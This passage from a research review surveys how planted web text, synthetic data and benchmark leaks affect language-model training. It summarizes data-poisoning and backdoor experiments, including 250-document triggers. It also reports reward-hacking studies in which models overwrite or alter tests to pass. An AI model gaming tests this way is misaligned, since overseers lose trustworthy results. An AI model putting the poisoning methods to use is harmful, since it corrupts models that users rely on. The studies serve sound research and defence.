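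Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Olmo 3's training documents. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished collection. Filtering removes pages, so the surviving pages would probably make up more than 0.13% of that collection. The comparison assumes that someone had added text to every page with a comment section.

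According to the paper's appendix, only about 23% of the pages with comment sections accept posts without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.03% of crawled pages. This correction is rough because the page counts in the appendix don't match those in the main scan.

The scan detects comment sections in saved page code, but not whether a site blocks automated posts or has moderators who delete them. The filtering results come from a single pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before filtering or score them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare snapshots of a page to find newly added text. Site owners could require accounts, limit how often people post, and moderate comments. The researchers did not test these measures.

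### Why advertisements fail and which claims survive rewriting

Automatically placed ads also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that they don't get into training data. When a person opens a page, a script runs an auction and fills the ad space with the winner's ad. Common Crawl saves the page code without running scripts, so it records an empty space. Of more than a million ad slots in the crawl, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text ad.

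A crawler that runs scripts, as a browser does, would capture little more of the advertisers' text. The researchers loaded 10,000 pages this way, and 76% of the ad slots held content from another site, in a frame that hides its contents from the host page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none that an advertiser had written. Most of it was Google's own suggested links, and the rest was stray code.

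This finding doesn't extend to commercial content in general, because the analysis left out sponsored articles, affiliate links and other promotion that a site's owner places in the page. Crawlers treat this material as ordinary text, and it is much closer to what GEO companies sell.

Text that passes the filters may still change before training, because some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages into cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested such rewriting on four kinds of planted text by asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

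| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of an instruction | 1.0% |
| Trigger string attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived 70% of the time, although their triggers mostly disappeared. Rewriting removes odd strings but preserves meaning, so a commercial claim is among the things most likely to get through. Rewriting could also cause problems if developers did it before quality filtering, because the same kind of rewriting raised scores in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's work. They report that earlier projects rewrote only pages that had already passed the filters.

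### What the planted text does to a model

To measure the effect on models, Graf and colleagues mixed planted text directly into training data. The text favored Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text scored between 51% and 57%, where 50% means no preference.

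The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added. The percentages in the headings are the planted text's share of the training tokens. "Tuned" models also went through instruction tuning, a later stage that teaches a model to answer requests. That stage contained no planted text.

| Model size | Untuned, 0.001% | Untuned, 0.01% | Untuned, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
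|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the effect is clear at every model size. At the lowest rate, it grows with model size, from 3 points to 11. Larger models aren't necessarily more susceptible, though, because the researchers also trained them on more text. A rate of 0.001% meant about 26,000 planted tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

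Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. With only 20 test statements for each pair of rivals, the remaining two or three points could easily be noise. Most of the experiments used text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed all the labels, so that the text read more like ordinary prose, the effect before tuning was about the same, but in the largest model it disappeared after tuning.

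The highest rate is also unrealistic for comments. A 37.5-word comment adds 5% to the text of a 750-word page, so even if 0.13% of all training documents contained such a comment, planted text would make up less than 0.01% of the tokens. These results give a seller little reason to expect scattered comments to make a finished chatbot prefer a brand. However, commercial models are much larger than 1.3 billion parameters and developers tune them differently, so the trend in the table may not continue.

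### Why 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report a more worrying result for a different goal, planting a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size.

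The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share of their data was far lower, at 0.00016% of the tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones an attacker needed.

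A backdoor is probably easier to plant than an opinion. A rare trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts what the poisoned documents teach about it. Statements about Boeing compete with everything else on the web about Boeing. The 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, created a reliable backdoor. In Graf and colleagues' largest model at the lowest rate, a similar amount, 520,000 tokens, shifted a preference by 11 points before tuning and about 2 points after it.

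Graf and colleagues combine the two studies to estimate that someone would need to add text to between 100,000 and a million web pages for 250 of them to reach the training set. The estimate assumes a comment of a few dozen words works as well as a poisoned document, but the documents in the backdoor experiment were more than 30 times as long. Souly and colleagues placed their documents straight into the training data, so they didn't test whether pages full of gibberish would pass a filter. Another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened with further training on clean text. Whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the full tuning of a commercial model remains open.

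### A real page in a released training set

Graf and colleagues simulated the first step of their chain, and the restyling and backdoor experiments began with text the researchers had prepared. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for pages that other people had put on the live web to waste crawlers' time or corrupt training data. Some of these sites generate endless nonsense pages for crawlers. Another serves fluent text and code that contain deliberate mistakes.

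Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sites in the first half of 2026. One of the three also appeared in earlier crawls that FineWeb's makers had used. Zhang and colleagues searched two of those crawls, which contained 36 captured pages from the site, and found one of those pages in the released FineWeb. The page was nonsense about the Red Sox and the population of Las Vegas, and its timestamp matched the crawl's to the second. One page in 36 is close to the 3% of the site's archived pages that survived when the researchers ran them through their own copy of the pipeline.

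They used the same method to find out what the filters respond to. Changing a single formatting feature of some nonsense pages raised the share that passed FineWeb's rules from 16.4% to 91.9%. DCLM's classifier rejected nearly all of these pages, so a learned filter can catch nonsense that simple rules miss. It did worse on fluent text that was deliberately false. People who checked a sample of this text found errors in 70% of the documents, but the classifier scored 42.6% of the text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also gave the false text a slightly higher average score than it gave ordinary FineWeb pages (1.21 against 1.14).

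Much of this text reads like technical documentation, which may be why it scores well. DCLM's full pipeline still removed almost all of it, but mostly through a formatting rule that also removes genuine documentation. The code filter passed 93.6% of the faulty code and 95.0% of real code. None of these filters checks whether a claim is true or a program works. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) reports a similar problem in fine-tuning data, where filtering by quality score removed some harmful examples, but the high-scoring ones that remained could still weaken a model's safety training.

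### The missing study

The people who run these sites want to obstruct AI companies, so their pages are not evidence about marketing content. No published study appears to have traced known commercially optimized pages into a released training set.

Commercial text in general certainly gets through the filters. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to label every line in 20,000 FineWeb documents, and the model classed 2.23% of the lines as promotion or spam. Two people who checked a sample agreed fairly well with the labels. But the labels don't show whether anyone wrote those lines to score well with a model grader, and much of FineWeb dates from before answer engines existed.

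The gap exists partly because Olmo 3's web data ends in 2024, while most of the growth that Tang and colleagues found in the Chinese network's recommendation lists came in 2025. Researchers could now search newer collections for that network's 466,357 articles, or for the clients named in them. They could also run a GEO detector on the pages that a filter keeps and the pages it discards, if they first measured how often the detector is wrong on each group. Either test would show whether optimized pages are more likely than ordinary ones to get through.

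## Training experiments: what models learn from machine-written and optimized text

Text that passes the filters matters only if training on it changes the model. Researchers have most studied model collapse, in which models get worse as they are trained repeatedly on earlier models' output. They disagree about how likely it is in practice, and much of the disagreement is about whether the old data is kept or replaced.

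### Replacing the old data

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024) distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare content, from late collapse, in which its output no longer resembles the original data and usually varies much less. The main cause is that a finite sample can miss rare content by chance. Suppose one document in a thousand is about a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them is about the disease. If none is, a model trained only on those documents can't learn about it.

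The main experiment in "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage in its training set, and the next generation trained only on those continuations. Perplexity on real text (lower is better) was 34 after training on the real articles and rose by 20 to 28 points over nine generations of synthetic data. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the last generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

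In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the model got only slightly worse. But that version made twice as many passes over the data, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference. Shumailov and colleagues warn against training indiscriminately on model output and recommend preserving access to human data.

### Keeping the old data

Text from new models usually joins the older text on the web instead of replacing it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two cases by pretraining sequences of small language models on short children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose from round to round when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests the effect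 of keeping the original data, not of keeping human-written text in particular.

As a simple example, suppose the model is a single number, an estimate of people's average height. A developer computes it from a batch of real measurements, generates a synthetic batch centered on that estimate, and computes the next estimate from the synthetic batch. Each batch's average differs from the number the batch is centered on by a random error e, in units where e² averages 1.

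If each batch replaces the last, the second estimate is the true height plus e₁ + e₂, the third adds e₃, and so on. The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up, and the expected squared error after n rounds is n. If the batches accumulate, the second estimate averages two batches, whose means are the true height plus e₁ and the true height plus e₁ + e₂, so it equals the true height plus e₁ + e₂/2. The third round adds e₃/3, and so on, so the expected squared error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The same formulas hold for linear regression, up to a constant factor. Dohmatob and colleagues proved the formula for replaced data, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that analysis to accumulating data.

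The middle column below covers a third case, in which the developer discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set each round (two batches in the second round, three in the third).

| Round | Error, data replaced | Error, replaced by a growing synthetic set | Error, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
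| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

More data makes the error grow more slowly, but only the original batch keeps it bounded. Likewise, the language models still got worse when trained on a growing but fully synthetic dataset, though more slowly.

Even when the error stays bounded, it can be much larger than it would have been with real data. Ten batches of real measurements would have reduced the error to 0.1, whereas one real batch and nine synthetic ones leave it at 1.55. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the related point that accumulating too much synthetic data can produce a worse model than using the real data alone. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests on face images, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the models stopped generating minor details such as glasses.

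### Where the dispute stands

Part of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, vanishing variety, and the loss of rare content. In one study of image models, error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. Its researchers called this collapse because error had increased. Gerstgrasser's group took the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because error had stopped increasing.

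Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, and his colleagues argue that the catastrophic versions depend on unrealistic conditions, above all the deletion of earlier data. They also consider how long total collapse would take in a simple model from Shumailov and colleagues' work. The expected number of model generations is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy, a measure of variety. With as much text as the web contains, that comes to trillions of generations. Rare content can disappear much sooner, as the disease example shows. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some of it to be lost, but they say nobody knows how much or how fast.

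Work from 2026 has not settled how much human data is needed to prevent model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed shares of real data do not stop it, but that enough human data can. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from each other and traces collapse to unstable sources. In these networks, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if the other model gets its information only from stable sources.

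The way a model generates text also affects the result. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) points out that common settings cut off improbable words, which removes rare content before any sampling error occurs and makes additional data less useful. Shumailov and colleagues generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which would tend to narrow it in the same way. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error rose faster when they made their models' word choices less random.

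Both sides expect a loss of rare content, but neither side's experiments show that a web with plenty of machine-written text will ruin the next model. For optimized content, selection by graders would add to the loss from sampling.

### Developers who rewrite the web on purpose

Developers deliberately add synthetic text to their training data and get better models, which is the strongest evidence against a general fear of such text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Some of the training text was web pages that a language model had rephrased, and some was "textbooks" it had written from keywords or outlines. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained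 on web text alone.

Training only on rephrased text was no better than training on web text, and training only on synthetic textbooks was clearly worse. Kang and colleagues call their evidence on model collapse mixed, because rephrasing caused no decline but the textbook mixtures showed patterns that collapse theory predicts. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text. Their web text was also unfiltered, so good filtering may have produced some of the same gain as rephrasing.

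*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) makes a more systematic comparison using filtered text. The group, which includes some of FineWeb's makers, generated over a trillion tokens. In the main experiments, they had a small model rewrite pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 4 or 5, using various formats, and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on the result. The table gives average scores on 12 tests. Training on the original pages alone gave a score of 11.82, and training on DCLM, the best existing dataset they tried, gave 13.77.

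| Pages rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |
| Lists of questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Math problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |

Every format did better when mixed with original text. The mixture outperformed DCLM at synthetic shares from 10% to 90%, and did best at 60% to 80%. Differences between repeated runs were far too small to explain the gains.

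Some of the improvement probably comes from practice with the tests' format. Rewriting pages as tables, each followed by a question and answer, raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues distinguish the data's general quality from its fit with the tests. They also checked for leaked test questions and found fewer in the rewritten text than in the original pages.

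The study also helps interpret Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's finding that Wikipedia-style rewriting raises a page's classifier score. When Niklaus and colleagues used a Wikipedia-style prompt, training on half rewritten and half original text scored 13.14, compared with 11.82 for the originals alone, so the higher classifier scores may be partly justified. Replacing half of the top-scoring pages with tutorial-style rewrites of pages that the classifier had scored 0 or 1 also gave a better result than the top-scoring pages alone (12.99), so a low-scoring page can still contain something worth learning.

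### Why found text is different

Developers who rewrite pages know which text is synthetic, so they can set its share and keep the originals, but synthetic text on the web is unlabeled. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies of model collapse offer no procedure for deciding what to do with an unlabeled corpus. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of pages in a recent crawl contain machine-written or machine-edited text, but their detector is much better at estimating the overall share than at classifying individual pages.

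The developer can also test a recipe on a small model and drop it if it fails, as some recipes that look good do. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, a small version of Qwen 3 followed the math prompt perfectly, while only 68% of outputs from SmolLM2, another small model, contained a complete solution. Yet across the four formats, SmolLM2's text produced better models, with an average score of 16.55 against 14.49. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to "template collapse". In the same sample, 115 of Qwen's outputs began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Someone who judged each page separately would have preferred Qwen's, because the repetition is visible only when pages are compared. A quality classifier that scores one page at a time can't detect it either.

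This kind of checking measures how well the resulting model performs, so it doesn't ensure that each rewritten page is true. But the developer is at least trying to improve a model, while a seller publishes a list of the best bicycles to increase sales. A developer who rewrites that list will probably keep its claims, since about two-thirds of the commercial claims in Graf and colleagues' test survived rewriting. The benefits of deliberate rewriting therefore don't extend to marketers' web content.

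### AI reviewers trained on AI reviews

*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a grader trained on another grader's output. It measures what happens to a model's judgment, whereas most research on synthetic data measures whether a model still writes well.

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on official peer reviews from 2018 to 2023 for ICLR, a large AI conference. They then used this model to generate reviews of papers from 2024. Next, they trained four copies of the model further, each on the same number of 2024 reviews, of which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% were generated. All four models then reviewed the same 2,000 papers, none of which had been used in training. The second-to-last column shows how much three reviews of the same paper differ in meaning, and the last column shows how much reviews differ across papers.

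| Generated reviews in training | Recommendations of 6 | Variety, same paper | Variety, across papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.4% | 0.159 | 0.609 |
| 33% | 43.3% | 0.153 | 0.584 |
| 66% | about 40% | 0.147 | 0.580 |
| 100% | 40.0% | 0.142 | 0.579 |

Most of the damage to the ratings and to variety across papers occurred with the first third of generated reviews. Harsh judgments also became rarer. The share of papers rated 3 fell from 20.1% with no generated reviews to 11.2% with only generated ones. When the official rating was a 3, the successor trained on official reviews also gave a 3 in 36.0% of cases. The successor trained on generated reviews gave a 3 in only 21.8% of those cases and a 5 or 6 in 68.5%. A grader with this fault would be easier to satisfy with mediocre work. Overall exact agreement with official recommendations fell only from 74.6% to 72.5%, so someone who checked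 just that figure could miss the problem.

Ho and colleagues also trained reviewer models for another round. They compared models whose predecessor had trained on a mix containing 33% generated reviews with models whose predecessor had trained on none. The two groups' reviews of the same paper varied about equally after a round of only official reviews, but after a round of only generated reviews, those from the group with earlier exposure varied 7.9% less.

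The researchers also tried to repair the worst-affected reviewer without retraining it. For 500 papers, they recorded how the model's internal activity differed between an official review and its own review, averaged the differences, and added the result to the model's activity whenever it wrote. Exact agreement rose from 72.5% to 73.4%, recovering a little under half of the loss, though the gain is not much larger than the variation between runs. The method also restored about a fifth of the lost variety across papers, but variety among reviews of the same paper fell further, from 0.142 to 0.132. It pushes every review in the same average direction, which may be why it didn't restore disagreement among reviews of the same paper. It still needs official reviews as a reference, although far fewer than retraining would.

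Greater variety doesn't guarantee better reviews, and some official reviews may contain AI-written text. The experiment used one small model and one conference, and no authors rewrote their papers to please the AI reviewer. If they had, their revisions could have exploited the lack of harsh judgments or exposed other weaknesses.

### Text that describes cheating

Optimized pages might also teach a model to game graders itself. Reward hacking means earning a high reward while violating the intent of the task, for example by changing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on text about this behavior is enough to encourage it. They generated two sets of documents about a fictional version of Claude, Anthropic's model. In one set, Claude always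 hacks its rewards when it can, and in the other it never does. The documents discussed the behavior without giving examples to copy.

After training on about 150 million tokens of the first set, a version of Claude Haiku hacked 7.2% of the test tasks, up from 4.1%. Training on the second set reduced the rate to 2.9%. One of the five models tested showed no increase after training on the first set. More serious behavior was very rare. After a further stage of training that rewarded only the format of answers, the model trained on the first set tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of coding tasks, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set.

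Realistic later training removed the increase in test overwriting and most of the other effects, much as instruction tuning removed most of the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment. Hu and colleagues' setup was also artificial, because they placed a huge amount of text on one subject at the end of pretraining. Some influence may have remained, however. When they then trained models in a setting that rewarded hacking, those trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about rewards much more often, although the training in between had suppressed the habit.

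Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, included such documents from the start of training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, plus about 1% synthetic documents on how AI systems behave in high-stakes situations. Documents about misbehavior raised the share of harmful choices from 45% to 51% on questions that the documents covered, and had no effect on other questions. Documents about good behavior lowered the share to 9%, and this effect carried over to other questions and persisted after later training. After the same later training, the model trained on documents about misbehavior chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary model. The documents covered deception and the pursuit of power more broadly, so the results are limited evidence about gaming graders in particular.

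Training a model on documents that describe cheating as acceptable can have effects that interviewing the model would miss. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They hoped that a model that saw hacking as harmless would not misbehave in other ways after learning to hack. The model did describe hacking more favorably. But when trained on coding problems with exploitable tests, it picked up hacking faster than models that learned it without the documents, and its misalignment scores on other tasks were higher (0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). Each range comes from only four or five runs, and model judges did the scoring.

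### Text that displays cheating

Examples of successful cheating may be more dangerous than descriptions of cheating, because the check used to collect good examples can be the same one the cheating fools. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with number puzzles. The model edits one file to solve the puzzle, and a second file tests the answer. The model can pass honestly or by changing the puzzle or the test. The researchers can always compute whether the original puzzle was solved, but the training reward depends only on the test.

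The researchers collected 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats, which the filter kept because they also passed. The researchers then trained eight other models on the puzzles by reinforcement learning. Without the collected solutions, only two learned to cheat. When the remaining models were fine-tuned on the solutions before reinforcement learning, two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time.

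The examples also influenced how the models cheated. A Qwen model that had seen them almost always overwrote the test, while a model that had discovered cheating by itself changed the target number in the puzzle. This fits the selection model of Ferbach and colleagues, in which rewards make an existing type of output more common. The fine-tuning data introduced a small amount of cheating, which the reward then increased.

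The share of cheats also mattered when the total number of examples was fixed at 2,000. Three small models learned to cheat more slowly when 5% of the examples were cheats than when 10% or 20% were. In the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues, by contrast, the number of poisoned documents mattered but their share hardly did.

These experiments offer limited evidence about web text, since none of them trained a model on product pages written for answer engines or on guides to GEO. Khalifa and colleagues' examples showed a model exactly how to cheat on the task it was about to practice. A product page contains only the finished text, so a model would have to learn the rewarded style without seeing the strategy behind it. Guides to GEO do describe strategies, but they are written for human marketers.

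### The missing comparison

The experiments also don't compare a model pretrained on web pages optimized for real graders with one pretrained on matched pages that were not optimized. That comparison would measure the effect of optimization itself. Ordinary machine-written text can't substitute for the optimized pages, because it may not have been written to score well. The rewritten pages of Niklaus and colleagues can't either, because the researchers designed their prompts to make text useful for training.

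A good test would have one language model produce two versions of each page in a set of human-written pages, one with ordinary editing and one revised until it scored well with a deployed answer engine or quality classifier. Researchers could then train a model on each set of versions and compare the models' factual accuracy, coverage of rare subjects and preference for the promoted products. They would also need to have the original grader and people score the models' writing. If the model trained on optimized pages scored better only with the grader, it would have learned to raise the grader's scores without becoming more useful. Chu and colleagues built pairs of this general kind to train their detector, but their 2,000 optimized texts are far too few for pretraining. Producing enough text is feasible, since Niklaus and colleagues rewrote about 10 billion tokens for each of their experiments.

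## Evidence from evaluations: when tests and test graders are contaminated

A model that has seen a test's answers can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure, even if the grader is perfect. So can a system built around the same model that grades the test, even if the questions are secret. These problems affect the test and its grader, whereas the spam in ClueWeb09 affected the documents that systems searched.

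### Quality filters that favor exam questions

Benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, are mostly public, and people copy their questions onto other websites. In *GAPERON*, a paper describing a family of French-English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) also tested whether quality classifiers make such leaks worse. They took 15 questions from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (school math problems) and 10 from GPQA (graduate-level science). They put each question and its answer in a separate document, hid the 35 documents among 99,965 web pages from FineWeb, and scored the whole collection with four quality classifiers.

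DCLM's classifier put all 25 MMLU and GSM8K documents in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked test documents high, though less consistently. Gaperon's own classifier, which was trained on an LLM's ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, did not rank them markedly higher than other documents. The comparison also included a classifier that detects textbook-like writing and had filtered data for the first OLMo model. In general, the classifiers that make training more efficient ranked the test documents higher.

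This can happen even if a classifier has never seen a test question. DCLM's classifier learned from chatbot instructions and Reddit explanations, which often consist of a short question, a direct answer and a little reasoning, as exam items do. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gives higher scores to text that would be useful in school, which includes exam questions with worked solutions.

If a developer keeps only the top 5% of the 100,000 documents, all 25 of those questions remain, and their share of the collection rises 20-fold, from 0.025% to 0.5%. Olmo 3's pipeline also repeats some high-scoring pages, so a model could train on a leaked question several times. Real leaks may score lower than the planted ones, because a question in the middle of a forum thread looks less like a clean exam item.

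Godey and colleagues ran the experiment to explain why test questions had become more common in real training data. They found 1% of MMLU's questions word for word in OLMo 1's training data, and 24% in OLMo 2's training data, which DCLM's classifier had filtered. Some matches are weak evidence of contamination, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and the two datasets differ in more than their filters.

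How the leaked questions affected the scores is also unclear. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model both scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest of MMLU, and Llama 3.1 scored 8.4 points higher. Either the same questions leaked into all three models' training data, or those questions are easier.

### Duplicates that a text search misses

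Developers usually look for leaks by searching the training data for runs of words from the test. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked instead for semantic duplicates, training examples that differ in wording from a test question but teach the model how to solve it. For example, one question in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data for Olmo 3 contain a function that does this with different code.

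The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. For each test question, an embedding model found the training examples closest in meaning, and an LLM judge decided which were duplicates. Every MBPP question had at least one duplicate, and so did 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems. Standard decontamination methods, applied together, would have removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

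The CodeForces figure depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If a judge wrongly accepted only 1% of pairs, 100 independent tries per question would produce a false duplicate for 63% of questions. On 190 hand-labeled pairs, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, though a second model rechecked the pairs it accepted. The judge also missed many real duplicates. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates. But flattening a list is such a common exercise that any large collection of code will contain it, and it's debatable whether that should count as contamination.

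To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on duplicates of half of each test's questions. They then tested it on that half ("seen") and the other half ("unseen"). The ranges cover several ways of making the duplicates.

| Test | Before | Exact copies, seen / unseen | Semantic duplicates, seen | Semantic duplicates, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
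| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66% | 88% / 87% | 86–88% | 86–88% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 37% | 48% / 43% | 28–39% | 28–37% |
| MBPP (programming) | 46% | 63% / 49% | 55% | 54% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on questions it hadn't seen as on those it had. Its score on a related detective test stayed flat, and the researchers call this pattern shallow generalization. The flat score is weak evidence, because the model started near chance there. Training on MBPP duplicates raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program. On ZebraLogic, training on semantic duplicates mostly didn't help.

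The worked solutions in the training examples came from Claude Opus 4.5, and a better teacher model produced larger gains on MuSR. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning a good method for that type of puzzle.

The researchers also estimated that each MBPP question naturally has four semantic duplicates per 10,000 training examples. Adding MuSR duplicates at that rate raised three models' scores on unseen questions by 10 to 11 points. This test was less natural than the rate implies, because Olmo 3's post-training data contain no natural duplicates of MuSR, and the researchers duplicated 125 questions at once, so MuSR puzzles made up 5% of the fine-tuning set.

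### How many copies it takes

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how exact copies of a test in the training data affect a model's accuracy when it must write out solutions. They trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. The models solved almost none of the problems with 10 copies or fewer, but accuracy jumped to near its maximum at around 100 copies.

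The 100 copies of the test made up 2% of the largest model's training text, which is a large share for one test. The test has about 1.4 million tokens, and the model trained on about 6.9 billion.

The models had memorized the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to or near zero. Making the models' word choices more random also lowered accuracy, because one wrong word can derail a memorized solution. At high contamination, raising the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40.

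Copies affected the models' predictions long before they affected accuracy. The researchers fitted the prediction error on MATH solutions to the curve

L = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is the computation spent on training, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. Without leaked copies, they estimated E at 3.594. Almost every model trained on even one copy had a lower error than that. By this measure, one copy was worth more than unlimited extra training on clean text, although it did not yet produce correct answers.

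Rewording removed the benefit in this study, whereas reworded duplicates were useful in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment. Differences between the models may explain this. Schaeffer and colleagues' models were too small to do competition math at all, so they could learn little from the test except its wording. A 7-billion-parameter model that already solves two-thirds of a test's puzzles can learn a method from examples.

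The effect of a small leak can also fade and then return. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) inserted five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets near the start of 25 billion tokens of further pretraining, using models with 500 million to 4 billion parameters. Scores jumped when the models saw the copies, but by the end of this pretraining their advantage over models trained without the copies had almost vanished. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the tests' official practice questions, which contained no leaks, and an advantage of 2 to 4 points returned in nearly every case.

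With ordinary fine-tuning, the advantage appeared only on the leaked tests. With reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on related tests that had not leaked, so the models had probably learned something from the test questions that carried over. The intervals around these results leave out variation between training runs, which matters for differences this small. Graf and colleagues found the opposite pattern for planted brand preferences, which mostly disappeared after tuning. Tuning on math problems gives a model practice at the leaked skill, but general instruction tuning does not reinforce a preference for a brand such as Citroën.

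### Finding the answers during the test

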